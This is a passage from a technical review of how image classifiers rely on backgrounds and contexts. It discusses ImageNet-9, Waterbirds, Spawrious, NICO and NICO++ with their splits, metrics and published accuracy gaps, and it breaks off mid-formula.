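The network trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of only 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by 2.3 points, and using more photographs of the same classes had no noticeable effect, so most of the difference remains unexplained. Among networks trained on the nine classes, the gap was 22 points for the least accurate and 13 for the most accurate, so more accurate networks seemed to depend less on the background.

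In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) confirm the basic result with many more networks. They tested 35 networks on objects pasted into 1,137 scenes. When the original object was removed and nothing was pasted in, six representative networks still predicted its exact class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

Bersch and colleagues removed the objects with software that fills in the missing area. Xiao's group had avoided such software because it might have learned, for example, that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect. Bersch's group had people supervise the process, which reduces this risk but may not remove it.

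Their main question was whether accuracy depends on how unusual the background is. To measure this, they used the numbers by which a network's last layer multiplies the features to get the score for a class. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the lists of numbers for two classes, the distance between the classes is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_j \rVert}$$

The distance between two objects is small when their lists are similar, as they are for a hen and other birds. The researchers averaged the distances from ten networks, then pasted each object into scenes whose original objects were close to it or far from it. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairs, and the decline appeared in all 35 networks. Pasting can't explain the decline, because every picture in the comparison contains a pasted object. The trend also held after the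 researchers accounted for the pasted object's size, its position and how visible its edges were.

For a minority of scenes, mostly ones with human-made surroundings, accuracy rose with distance instead of falling. The curve also had a different shape when the researchers measured distance using WordNet, a database of how words are related. So a background that seems odd to a person doesn't necessarily cause errors.

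They also looked inside one network that divides a picture into small squares and combines the information from them. Some of its answers were wrong even though many squares indicated the correct object. This is similar to Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that networks had learned to recognize the birds but gave the background too much weight. But most of the extra errors at large distances occurred on pictures in which few squares indicated the correct object.

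### Pasted birds with a planted pairing

Sagawa and colleagues used the same cut-and-paste idea to make Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds, but they did the pasting before training so they could control how strongly the bird and the background go together. They cut the birds out along hand-drawn outlines and pasted them onto photographs of oceans, lakes and two types of forest. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird is on its usual background, compared with 50% in the test set.

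Rough edges are less of a concern in Waterbirds than in ImageNet-9, because the birds in the training images have them too. That reason doesn't apply to a model that has never trained on Waterbirds, and Hosseini and colleagues warn that chat models may make mistakes on these pictures simply because they look unnatural.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the test pictures are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues reported 97.3% for plain training, but they weighted the four groups of pictures by their size in the training set, so the unusual pairings count for only 5% of the average. Roder and Schweighofer counted every test picture equally and got 93.6%.

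Worst-group accuracy also varies a lot with the details of training. In the 2019 study, it was 60.0% with standard settings and 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights. When the researchers stopped after one pass through the training set, it was 6.7%, although average accuracy was still 93.8%. In repeats of the experiment in 2022 and 2026, worst-group accuracy was about 74% and 75%. Plain training on Waterbirds therefore reliably produces a biased classifier, but no single figure describes how biased it is.

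Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, checked whether the background is really what makes Waterbirds difficult. They compared a plainly trained network with one whose training gave more weight to rare groups, and calculated

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{plain network})}$$

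If the spurious correlation is the main difficulty, correcting for it should help, and $K$ should be well above zero. For Waterbirds, $K$ was 1.32. Adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it and adding noise to the birds raised it, as one would expect if the network selects between two cues. When Bell and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with city and country scenes, $K$ was again 1.32, so the effect isn't specific to water.

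Their results for a benchmark made from ImageNet-9 were much worse. $K$ was about zero, plain training did almost equally well on every group, and different training methods got similar results. They conclude that the benchmark is not a valid way to rank methods for reducing the bias. But this doesn't undermine the 14.3-point gap, which is the difference between one network's accuracy on two sets of pictures, not a ranking of methods.

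Waterbirds shows that a classifier trained in the ordinary way will learn a background cue if the cue is strong enough. It can't measure how strong such cues are in real photographs, because the researchers chose to match the background to the bird type in 95% of the training images.

### Dogs made to order

Lynch and colleagues generated the dog pictures in their benchmark, Spawrious, instead of cutting and pasting. The benchmark has 152,064 pictures of four breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) on six backgrounds (desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain). The researchers wrote a template with slots for the breed, fur colour, pose, place and time of day, and used an image generator to produce pictures from it. A second program captioned each picture, and they discarded pictures whose captions lacked important words such as "dog".

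One of the hard tests works as follows. There are two sets of training pictures. In one, 97% of the bulldogs are in the jungle and 3% are on a beach, and in the other the split is 87% to 13%. The other breeds follow the same pattern, each with its own main background and the same beach. In the test, every breed moves:

| Breed | Main background in training | Background in testing | Breed usually there in training |
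|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Dachshund |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Labrador |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Corgi |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Bulldog |

A classifier that used only the background would get every test picture wrong, while one that used only the dog would do as well as it did in training. Lynch's group calls this a one-to-one design because each background goes with one breed.

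In a many-to-many design, two breeds share two backgrounds. In the hard version, all the training bulldogs and dachshunds are on beaches or snow, and all the labradors and corgis are on mountains or in deserts. The two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds in the test. During training, a beach narrows the answer to two breeds, and the classifier has to look at the dog to choose between them. If it still uses the background to pick the pair in the test, it will always be wrong, however well it can tell a bulldog from a dachshund.

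All the networks in the 2023 study scored 98% to 99% on new pictures with the same pairings as in training. In the many-to-many design, a network using only the background would get just half of the pictures right, so these networks had learned something about the dogs. The next table shows the accuracy of networks with plain training once the pairings changed. ResNet-18 is a smaller version of ResNet-50, and both were pretrained on ImageNet.

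| Network and study | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, hard |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Lynch and colleagues | 65.65% | 47.02% |
| ResNet-50, Lynch and colleagues | 71.32% | 58.70% |
| ResNet-50, Roder and Schweighofer | 87.9% | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50, Roder and Schweighofer, worst group | 71.7% | 51.3% |

Random guessing would get 25%. Every figure is far below 98% but far above the zero that a classifier using only the background would get, so the networks used both the dog and the background. The networks trained on Waterbirds also used both the object and the background.

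The many-to-many test is probably harder because its training set has no exceptions to the link between breed and background. In the one-to-one design, the beach pictures show all four breeds in the same place, so learning what distinguishes the breeds helps the network classify those pictures. Roder and Schweighofer give the same explanation for why several corrective methods also did worse on the many-to-many tests.

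Their 2026 averages are about 16 points higher than the 2023 ones for the same type of network, so the exact figures again depend on training. The difficulty labels are not very stable either. In the 2026 results, the worst group in the "medium" one-to-one test had an accuracy of 34.5%, less than half that of the worst group in the "hard" one. Lynch and colleagues had no theory of what makes a test hard and chose the final tests by how well plain training did on them, so the low accuracy on the hard tests is partly a result of selection.

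The specific mistakes are better evidence than the averages. In the hard one-to-one test, the most common error was labeling a dachshund "labrador". The test dachshunds were on snow, as were most of the labradors in the training images. If dachshunds were just harder to see against snow, we would expect the errors to be spread more evenly across the other three breeds.

That matters because an image generator may draw a dog differently depending on the scene, perhaps smaller on a mountain or with paler fur in snow. Changing the background could then change the dog as well, and nobody checked each picture for this. Such changes to the dog would lower accuracy, but they wouldn't so easily explain why the wrong answers match the backgrounds.

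Dogs may also be an easy case for these networks. ImageNet-9's dog class combines 116 of ImageNet's original classes, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained extensively to tell dogs apart. Roder and Schweighofer built a similar many-to-many test with generated pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings, such as city streets and highways. Plain training reached 37.9% accuracy on average and 9.5% in the worst group, although the second figure varied a lot between runs. The results for dogs on Spawrious could therefore underestimate how much a network relies on the background when pretraining has taught it less about the objects.

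## How does NICO build shifted training and test sets?

NICO contains ordinary photographs, and researchers create a shift only by using the context labels to choose which ones to train on and which to test on. This avoids pasting or generating pictures, which can change more than the background.

### Collecting the photographs

The 2019 dataset has nearly 25,000 photographs, covering 19 classes (ten animals and nine vehicles) and 188 contexts. He, Shen and Cui count a context once for every class that has it, so "dog on snow" and "cat on snow" are two of the 188, and there are only about 65 different context labels. Some labels, like "on snow", occur with most classes, and others, like "double decker", with just one.

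The researchers first picked the classes from the object names in MSCOCO, an older collection of everyday photographs. They wanted classes that look very different from each other, so NICO has dogs and cats but no separate dog breeds.

To find contexts, the researchers looked up which tags often accompany each class in YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million files from Flickr. They dropped tags that occurred with only a few classes, then reviewed the rest by hand, keeping those that described the surroundings or an attribute of the object, such as its colour or what it was doing. Contexts that several classes share are the most useful, because the same context, such as snow, can then appear with dogs in training and with cats in testing.

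Next they searched Google and Bing images for each class name combined with each of its contexts, such as "dog on snow", and took the top results as candidates. They threw out photographs that didn't show both the class and the context, and tried to get enough photographs for every context and similar numbers across contexts. They did not crop the photographs or prefer ones with the object in the middle, so a dog in NICO may be small or off to one side.

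Searching for combinations by name, as Kattakinda and Feizi also did, provides images of pairings that would be almost absent from an ordinary collection. But as a result, NICO's counts don't measure how often dogs appear on snow, and anyone who wants a realistic mix needs another source for the proportions.

### Ten contexts for dogs

NICO has 1,624 photographs of dogs. The last column below counts how many of the nine other animals have the same context.

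| Dog context | Photographs | Other animals with this context |
|---|---|---|
| On beach | 280 | 2 |
| Eating | 264 | 7 |
| On snow | 238 | 8 |
| On grass | 158 | 8 |
| Lying | 143 | 6 |
| In water | 139 | 6 |
| In cage | 122 | 4 |
| Running | 101 | 2 |
| At home | 92 | 4 |
| In street | 87 | 3 |

None of these labels is a season. Snow only approximates winter, since a dog in a street or at home may also have been photographed in January. Street, home and beach are places. Eating, lying and running describe the dog rather than its surroundings, so a test on "running" dogs mostly tests how posture affects the classifier.

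Each class also has its own list of ten contexts (nine for buses and trains). Only dogs, cats, elephants and horses have the context "in street", and birds have no snow photographs. Zhang and colleagues removed these differences in NICO++.

The context labels can overlap, since a dog running on a beach fits two of them. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) decided that few of the animal contexts were distinct environments and split the photographs by colour instead.

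Even so, the labels are good enough for a rough version of a season or location test. Zhang, Liu and Li (2019) built both in *Robust Multi-Instance Learning with Stable Instances*, to test programs that had to decide whether a photograph contained a dog. In the season task, most training dogs were on snow and a few were on grass, and the test set reversed this. The test photographs without dogs also had grass more often than snow, and some showed other animals on grass. In the location task, most training dogs were in urban settings (in cages, at home, in streets) and most test dogs were in natural ones.

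Three standard methods that made no correction for the shift scored 74.5% to 76.2% on the season task and 72.0% to 73.5% on the location task. There is no matching score on an unshifted test, so we can't tell how many of the errors the shift caused.

### Four settings

He, Shen and Cui describe four typical ways to divide the photographs. Each starts from a target class, here dogs, and uses the other animals as counterexamples. This table shows one way to build each setting:

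| Setting | Training dogs | Test dogs | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum bias | A random 80% | The other 20% | Random |
| Proportional bias | 200 on snow, 40 from each other context | 38 from each context | Random |
| Compositional bias | Every context except street, home and beach | Street, home and beach | No special rule |
| Adversarial bias | Every context except street, home and beach | Street, home and beach | Training includes cats in streets |

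The minimum bias setting is close to an ordinary i.i.d. test. The split ignores context, so about 15% of the dog images in both the training and test sets show snow, with some random variation. This setting is a necessary baseline for the others, because a change of context can't explain a network's poor performance on it.

Proportional bias keeps every context in both sets and changes how common each one is. The dominant ratio measures how lopsided a set is:

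$$\text{dominant ratio} = \frac{N_{\text{dominant}}}{N_{\text{minor}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{dominant}}$ is the number of photographs in the most common context and $N_{\text{minor}}$ is the average number in each of the others. With 200 dogs on snow and 40 in each of the nine other contexts, the ratio is 5:1. NICO has 238 dogs on snow, which leaves 38 for the test set. A test set balanced across contexts can therefore have 38 dogs from each, or 380 in total, and the share of dogs on snow falls from 36% in training to 10% in testing.

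A ratio of 5:1 sounds more extreme than it is. There are nine minor contexts, and together they contain 360 dogs, so nearly two thirds of the training dogs are not on snow. If $r$ is the dominant ratio and there are ten contexts, the share of the dominant one is

$$\frac{r}{r + 9}$$

For 90% of the dogs to be in snow, as in the opening example of the winter classifier, the ratio would have to be 81:1. Even with all 238 images of dogs in snow, the training set could include only about three dogs from each of the other contexts.

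How much the snow helps a classifier recognize dogs also depends on how many photographs show other animals on snow. Suppose each of the eight other animals with a snow context contributes 40 snow photographs. The training set then has 520 photographs taken on snow, of which 200, or 38%, show dogs. "Dog" is the best guess from the snow alone, but it would usually be wrong, so training still strongly pushes the network to learn what the animals look like. He, Shen and Cui picked each animal's dominant context at random in their experiments. If two animals get the same dominant context, that context can't help the network tell them apart.

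Compositional bias means that some contexts are missing from training. Leaving out street, home and beach gives 1,165 dog images for training and 459 for testing. Testing only on the missing contexts is domain generalization in the strict sense. It's better to test on 87 images from each of the three contexts than on all 459, because 61% of the 459 show dogs on beaches and would dominate the average. He, Shen and Cui tested on all the contexts in one version of this setting, including those used in training. In the other, they trained on seven contexts and tested on the remaining three.

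In the compositional setting, the network has never seen a dog in a street, but it also hasn't learned that streets and dogs don't go together. With adversarial bias, it learns this from training photographs of other animals in streets. NICO has 177 cats, 90 elephants and 77 horses in streets. If all 344 photographs are used for training, the rule "an animal in a street is not a dog" fits every one of them, but it misclassifies every street dog in the test set.

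Street is then a confounding context, meaning one that appears in training only with other classes and in testing with the target class. Home and beach can also be confounding contexts, since NICO has cats, cows, horses and rats at home, and horses and monkeys on the beach. The researcher can also reverse the setting: if the training set includes many dogs on snow, the 137 snow cats can go in the test set, where snow will push the network towards "dog".

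Each setting has a "targeted" version, in which the people training the network know what mix of contexts the test will have, and a "general" version, in which they don't. He, Shen and Cui consider the general version more realistic. It is also harder, because they can't adjust the training set to match an unknown test.

### Measuring the size of the shift

Dominant ratios and numbers of missing contexts aren't on a common scale, so nobody can say from them alone whether a 5:1 ratio is a bigger shift than three missing contexts. He, Shen and Cui therefore defined the Non-I.I.D. Index (NI). For a class $C$, such as dogs, it is

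$$NI(C) = \left\lVert \frac{\overline{g(X^C_{\text{train}})} - \overline{g(X^C_{\text{test}})}}{\sigma\big(g(X^C)\big)} \right\rVert_2$$

The feature extractor $g$ is the part of a network that turns a photograph into features. The bars mean averages, so the numerator is the difference between the average features of the training dogs and those of the test dogs. The denominator $\sigma$ is each feature's standard deviation over all the dogs in both sets. The double lines mean that we square the resulting ratios, add them up and take the square root.

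Suppose there are only two features. Their averages differ by 0.3 and 0.4 between training and testing, and their standard deviations are also 0.3 and 0.4. Each feature has then moved by exactly one standard deviation:

$$NI = \sqrt{\left(\frac{0.3}{0.3}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.4}{0.4}\right)^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

NI would be 7.07 if each of 50 features moved by one standard deviation. NI values from networks with different numbers of features are therefore not comparable, and even two networks with the same number may extract quite different features from the same dogs.

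To check that NI measures something relevant, He, Shen and Cui made three small datasets from ImageNet. Each had ten kinds of animal, and each kind was represented by one randomly chosen narrower class, such as Labradors for dogs. They trained a network on each dataset and calculated NI and the test error for every class. NI was above zero for every class, and its correlation with the test error was 0.95.

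That correlation is very strong, but the same network supplied both the features and the errors, which weakens it as evidence. A network that has memorised details of its training photographs will extract somewhat different features from new photographs and misclassify more of them. NI and the error could then rise together even if the sources of the photographs did not differ.

NICO's baseline suggests that this happens. When He, Shen and Cui split the photographs at random, average NI was 3.85 for animals and 3.20 for vehicles. With about 800 training and 200 test photographs per animal, chance alone should make the two sets' averages differ by about 0.08 standard deviations per feature, which would give an NI of only about 0.6 across the 50 features in the network's second-to-last layer. The more likely reason for the high values is that the network had adapted its features to the training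 photographs. He, Shen and Cui instead attribute them to NICO's varied contexts and unusual viewpoints, but a random split puts the same variety into both sets.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, tested NI on handwritten digits coloured red or green. They kept the link between colour and class fixed at 0.1 in training and varied it in testing:

| Link between colour and class in testing | NI |
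|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.40 |
| 0.7 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 (same as in training) | 0.39 |
| 0.1, with blue added to the test digits | 10.76 |

In the first five rows, NI falls steadily as the test set becomes more like the training set, which is encouraging, but it doesn't reach zero when there is no shift. In the last row, blue is new in the test set, like a context missing from training. Ye and colleagues call this diversity shift. In the rows above, the colours are familiar and only their link to the class changes, which they call correlation shift. Another problem is that NI combines the two into one number, so a researcher can't tell from a high value which kind is present.

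NI compares only averages, so it can miss a shift that leaves them unchanged. For example, if one feature is brightness, a test set with half its dogs on snow and half on dark asphalt can have the same average brightness as a training set with every dog on grey gravel, and that feature would add nothing to NI.

The formula for dogs also uses only dog images. Adding 177 street cats to the training set doesn't change the dog images in either set, so it can affect the NI for dogs only by changing the features that the network learns. With a fixed feature extractor, such as a network pretrained on other images, the compositional and adversarial rows of the table of settings would have exactly the same NI for dogs, although the adversarial setting is meant to be harder.

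NI is most useful for comparing splits of the same dataset with the same kind of network. He, Shen and Cui used it this way to show that their settings can control the shift. With animals, NI rose as the gap between the dominant ratios in training and testing widened. With vehicles, it fell as they included more contexts in training. For the adversarial setting, they chose four animals as targets, and NI rose with the number of confounding contexts. Ranked by NI, the settings fell in the expected order overall, from minimum to adversarial bias. ImageNet doesn't offer this control. When they represented the same animals by different narrower classes, NI changed unpredictably.

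### The first results

The first network that He, Shen and Cui trained on NICO was small, with five layers that scan the image for patterns and three more that combine the results. With plain training, from scratch and on 64-pixel photographs, it reached the following accuracies:

| Setting | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum bias | Ten animals | 49.60% |
| Minimum bias | Nine vehicles | 63.0% |
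| Proportional bias, as the test mix gets closer to the training mix | Ten animals | 37.17%, rising to 43.23% |
| Three unseen contexts, as the dominant ratio in training goes from 1:1 to 5:1 | Nine vehicles | 37.07%, falling to 33.73% |

The network got half of the animals wrong even with no deliberate shift. Random guessing would get 10% right, so it had learned a good deal, but it was trained on only 8,000 photographs, and at this resolution a dog that fills a quarter of the picture's width is only 16 pixels across. An accuracy of 37% under a shift therefore doesn't mean that the shift caused all of the errors.

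The shift may not explain all of the 12-point difference between 49.60% and 37.17%, because the training sets can't have been the same size, and a smaller training set would lower the accuracy by itself. He, Shen and Cui's tests of proportional bias used a training ratio of 5:1, and NICO doesn't have enough animal photographs for a training set of 8,000 at that ratio. Even if every animal's largest context were the dominant one and went entirely into training, the set could contain only about 5,700 photographs.

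The rise from 37.17% to 43.23% is better evidence, because only the test mix changed. The network did about six points better when the test had more photographs from the contexts that dominated training. Those contexts may simply have been easier, as a dark dog is easy to see on snow. But the dominant context was chosen at random for each of ten animals, which makes it less likely that the easy contexts were all dominant ones.

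In the vehicle results, leaving contexts out of training seems to have lowered accuracy much more than mixing them unevenly. Even when the seven training contexts were equally common (a ratio of 1:1), the network got only 37.07% right in the three unseen ones, compared with 63.0% under minimum bias. Making one context dominant lowered accuracy by another 3.3 points. (With seven contexts, a ratio of 5:1 gives the dominant one 45% of the photographs.) The 26-point difference is only a rough guide, because the training sets again differed and the unseen contexts may have been harder.

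He, Shen and Cui used these scores as the baseline for CNBB, their method of balancing the photographs in each training batch. Most later work has used NICO to compare methods on the same split, which avoids the problem of unequal training sets.

### Harder splits from the same photographs

NICO has no official split that everyone uses, so "accuracy on NICO" may refer to quite different tasks in different papers. Researchers still use NICO, including for new kinds of model. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) used its photographs to study CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

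In *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) combined several of the shifts in one split of the animal photographs. For every animal, they used seven contexts in training and kept three for the test. The number of training photographs varied widely between contexts. A sheep, for example, might have ten photographs on grass for every five in water and one on a road. They also gave each animal a different dominant context as far as they could, so that each dominant context was associated with one animal. ResNet-18 with plain training classified 42.61% of the test photographs correctly.

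That is higher than the 37.17% that He, Shen and Cui's network scored under a milder-looking shift. These scores are of little use for comparing the studies, because the networks, training sets and test photographs were all different.

Ye and colleagues made a simpler split in which the effect of the context is easier to see. They merged all the animals into one class and all the vehicles into another, and used only four contexts. The table adds up their two training sets:

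| | On snow | In forest | On beach | On grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training animals | 30 | 790 | 30 | 790 |
| Training vehicles | 790 | 30 | 790 | 30 |
| Test animals | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Test vehicles | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |

A classifier that ignored the object and labeled everything on snow or a beach a vehicle and everything else an animal would get 96% of the training photographs right and 10% of the test photographs. ResNet-18 with plain training got 72.1% of the test photographs right, so it used the object to a large extent, as networks did on Waterbirds and Spawrious. Because ImageNet contains many of the same animals and vehicles, Ye and colleagues did not pretrain the network, so it must have learned to recognize them from NICO.

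The 72.1% is probably higher than ordinary training would give, though. Ye and colleagues tried 20 random combinations of training settings and kept the network that did best on 400 extra photographs, with 50 animals and 50 vehicles in each context. Context doesn't help to tell animals from vehicles in such a balanced set, so this procedure favours networks that rely on it less. Choosing by accuracy on an i.i.d. test set could well have favoured a worse network.

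The split also shows that a better index than NI is hard to get. Ye and colleagues' own measure of correlation shift can be written for a handful of contexts $z$ and classes $y$ as

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_y \big|p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)\big|$$

where $p$ stands for shares in the training set and $q$ for shares in the test set. All four contexts are equally common in both sets, so each square root is 0.25. Animals make up 3.7% of the training photographs on snow and 90% of the test photographs on snow, a difference of 0.863, and the difference is equally large for the other contexts. The result is 0.86 on a scale from zero to one.

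Ye and colleagues estimated the same quantity from a network's features, without using the context labels, and got 0.24. They also got 0.11 for diversity shift, although every context in the test set also occurs in training. Their measure distinguishes between two kinds of shift, which NI can't do, but like NI it depends on what a network extracts from the photographs. Where context labels exist, counting the photographs in each cell describes the shift more directly.

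## What does NICO++ show about season and location?

Researchers can't use the original NICO to test what happens when every class moves to a new season or place at once, because its classes have different contexts. Domain generalization in the usual sense requires leaving a context out of training for every class and then testing every class in it. Zhang and colleagues identify the differing contexts as a shortcoming of NICO, and they gave NICO++ a set of shared contexts to fix it.

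### Ten shared contexts and ten of each class's own

NICO++ has 232,400 photographs of 80 classes: 40 animals, 12 plants, 14 vehicles and 14 other objects. All classes share ten contexts, which are grass, water, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark. Each shared context covers several narrower settings. For example, "water" includes swimming, pools and rivers. Every class also has ten contexts of its own, which makes 810 in total.

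For dogs, the extra contexts include lying, running, eating, wearing clothes and standing on stairs. Two others, "pug dog" and "teddy dog", are kinds of dog, so a test on them would measure whether a classifier recognizes an unfamiliar-looking dog. The list for bears includes 119 photographs of wombats, which aren't bears.

Zhang and colleagues entered more than 32,000 phrases, such as "dog sitting on grass", into several search engines and downloaded over a million images. Two people then labelled the class and context of each image, and the researchers kept only the images on which both agreed, less than a quarter of the total. This check catches a mistake made by one person, but not one made by both. It also doesn't stop contexts from overlapping, as they do in NICO.

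Dogs are the largest class. These are the numbers of dogs and cats in the shared contexts:

| Context | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 886 | 353 |
| Winter | 831 | 699 |
| Grass | 488 | 455 |
| Outdoor | 456 | 249 |
| Indoor | 437 | 518 |
| Sand | 410 | 238 |
| Dim | 322 | 241 |
| Autumn | 311 | 224 |
| Rock | 240 | 187 |
| Dark | 239 | 228 |
| **Total** | **4,620** | **3,392** |

Winter photographs make up 18% of the dog images in NICO++ and 21% of the cat images, so winter hardly helps to tell the two apart. A researcher who wants winter to predict "dog" has to create that link by choosing which photographs to train on. In Kattakinda and Feizi's collection, by contrast, snow was twice as common with dogs as with cats.

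Other classes have far fewer photographs. In the autumn context, 23 of the 80 classes have exactly 50, including penguins, sharks and pineapples, and only 21 have 200 or more.

### Plain training against the oracle

A classifier may score low in a new context only because objects are hard to recognize there. A dog in the dark is hard to recognize even for a classifier trained on thousands of dark photographs. NICO++ therefore includes an oracle, a model of the same kind trained on other photographs from the test contexts. The gap between the plainly trained model's score and the oracle's is a better measure of how much the shift lowers performance than the plain score alone.

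The April 2022 version of the paper has three splits. In each, Zhang and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on six shared contexts, and tested it on the other four.

| Contexts left out of training | Test context | Plain training | Oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand, winter, outdoor, dark | Sand | 80.95% | 86.42% | 5.5 |
| | Winter | 79.96% | 86.68% | 6.7 |
| | Outdoor | 73.30% | 84.44% | 11.1 |
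| | Dark | 76.27% | 84.59% | 8.3 |
| Autumn, winter, dark, dim | Autumn | 81.47% | 87.79% | 6.3 |
| | Winter | 79.53% | 87.86% | 8.3 |
| | Dark | 78.13% | 84.33% | 6.2 |
| | Dim | 77.19% | 85.18% | 8.0 |
| Rock, indoor, outdoor, dim | Rock | 79.87% | 83.69% | 3.8 |
| | Indoor | 58.18% | 79.14% | 21.0 |
| | Outdoor | 77.39% | 83.58% | 6.2 |
| | Dim | 74.91% | 84.27% | 9.4 |

The size of the gap depends on how the researchers trained the oracle. For this table, they pooled the photographs from all four test contexts, trained the oracle on 70% of them, and tested it on 20%. They also trained a separate oracle for each context, which usually scored higher. Indoors, for example, the separate oracle reached 84.31%, which widens the gap from 21 points to 26.

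A separate oracle can learn how common each class is in the winter photographs, which gives it an advantage that has little to do with recognizing objects in winter. Dogs outnumber computer monitors in these photographs by almost 17 to one, so "dog" is a much better guess than "monitor" when the picture is unclear.

A later version of the paper has higher oracle scores for the first two splits. In the first split, they are 90.03% for winter and 88.54% for outdoor, which increases the gap from 6.7 to 10.1 points for winter and from 11.1 to 15.2 points for outdoor. The outdoor gap is larger in both versions.

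For the version published in 2023, Zhang and colleagues defined official splits with six contexts. They trained on four contexts at a time and tested on the remaining two:

| Test context | Left out together with | Plain training | Oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Dim | 82.31% | 90.27% | 8.0 |
| Autumn | Rock | 81.89% | 91.18% | 9.3 |
| Rock | Autumn | 79.76% | 89.98% | 10.2 |
| Outdoor | Water | 76.80% | 88.55% | 11.8 |
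| Water | Outdoor | 71.01% | 86.23% | 15.2 |
| Dim | Grass | 72.42% | 89.29% | 16.9 |

Plain training does almost as badly in dim light as in water. The oracle gets 89% of the dim photographs right, so a network that has trained on dim photographs can usually recognize the objects in them. Without the oracle's result, plain training's low score could simply mean that dim photographs are hard.

### Season, place and light

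Zhang and colleagues sort the shared contexts into three groups: location (such as indoor and outdoor), background (such as water and grass), and time (autumn, winter, dim and dark). The time group combines season with light. It's better to separate them here, because a photograph taken at noon in January has little in common with one taken at dusk in July.

A new season lowers accuracy. The gap is 9.3 points for autumn in the official splits and 6.7 to 8.3 points for winter in the early splits, or more with the higher oracle. But other changes, such as moving indoors, into water or into dim light, produce the worst results.

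The gaps differ more among places than between the typical place and the typical season, so these results don't show that place matters more than season in general. Grass and rock are also surroundings, and their gaps are about the same as autumn's. The results for light also vary between splits. The gap for dim photographs is 16.9 points in the official splits but 8.0 in one of the early splits, where the network had six training contexts instead of four and the oracle scored lower.

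The labels also describe how a photograph looks rather than when it was taken, so much of the winter test is probably a test of snow, which is a background. "Outdoor" is a strange label too, since most photographs on grass, sand or rock are also taken outdoors. The paper says the shared contexts cover nature, season, humanity and light, so "outdoor" probably means streets, yards and other places people have built. If so, it's the closest NICO++ comes to the dog in a street.

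The early NICO++ splits don't settle whether training on autumn photographs helps a classifier in winter. It might help because the classifier has already seen the same kinds of places in two seasons. With pretraining, winter accuracy was 79.96% when the training set included autumn and dim photographs, and 79.53% when sand and outdoor photographs replaced them. The difference is too small to suggest that autumn helped. Without pretraining, the same change lowered winter accuracy from 57.88% to 50.45%, which is more consistent with autumn helping, but accuracy in the dark rose by ten points even though the training set had lost its dim photographs.

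Small differences between gaps are weak evidence. In the later version, the winter oracle scores 90.03% in one split and 92.05% in the other, so the choice of split alone can move a gap by about two points. The six official scores also come from three different networks, because each pair of test contexts requires its own training set. The autumn and water scores therefore reflect different training data as well as different test photographs.

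The very large indoor gap may also be partly due to how rare monitors are in the training photographs. There are 313 indoor photographs of monitors, but only 50 to 67 in each of the other shared contexts. The six training contexts of that split therefore contain 312 monitors and 3,165 dogs, a ratio of about one to ten, while the indoor photographs contain 313 monitors and 437 dogs. A network that has learned that monitors are rare will choose "monitor" too seldom indoors, even if it ignores the walls and furniture.

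The main limitation of these scores is that they average over all the classes, so they don't show how accurate a classifier is on dogs. Dogs make up about 5% of the winter photographs, so a classifier could get every winter dog wrong and still have about 95% accuracy on winter as a whole. In autumn, where dogs are about 3% of the photographs, it could still have about 97%. Worst-group accuracy requires a separate score for each combination of class and context, such as dogs in winter or dogs on the street. The published scores average over these combinations, but anyone with the photographs could use the NICO++ labels to calculate it.

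### Which photographs are public

Few people can run the winter test because the winter photographs weren't public when the paper came out in 2023. Only six of the ten shared contexts were available, and the official splits use those six: autumn, rock, dim, grass, outdoor and water. Winter, sand, indoor and dark were missing, probably because the organisers of a 2022 competition needed unseen photographs for its tests.

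The project's public code still uses these six contexts and 60 of the 80 classes, and the rest seem not to have been released since. Later papers that report results "on NICO++" therefore typically use 60 classes. They can test on autumn, but the scores for winter and indoor photographs come from the group that built the dataset, and others can't easily check them.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

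The gaps measure how much a shift reduces one kind of network's performance. Zhang and colleagues also wanted to describe the shift in the dataset itself, as He, Shen and Cui had tried to do with NI. They divide this shift into covariate shift and concept shift. Covariate shift is a change in which images occur, such as fewer dogs on snow and more in streets. Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same image, as would happen if the people who labelled the training set called huskies dogs and the people who labelled the test set called them wolves.

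To define covariate shift, take any two classifiers $h_1$ and $h_2$ and let $L(h_1, h_2)$ be the share of photographs on which they give different answers. Then look for the pair whose rate of disagreement changes most between training and testing:

$$M_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{h_1, h_2} \big|L_{\text{train}}(h_1, h_2) - L_{\text{test}}(h_1, h_2)\big|$$

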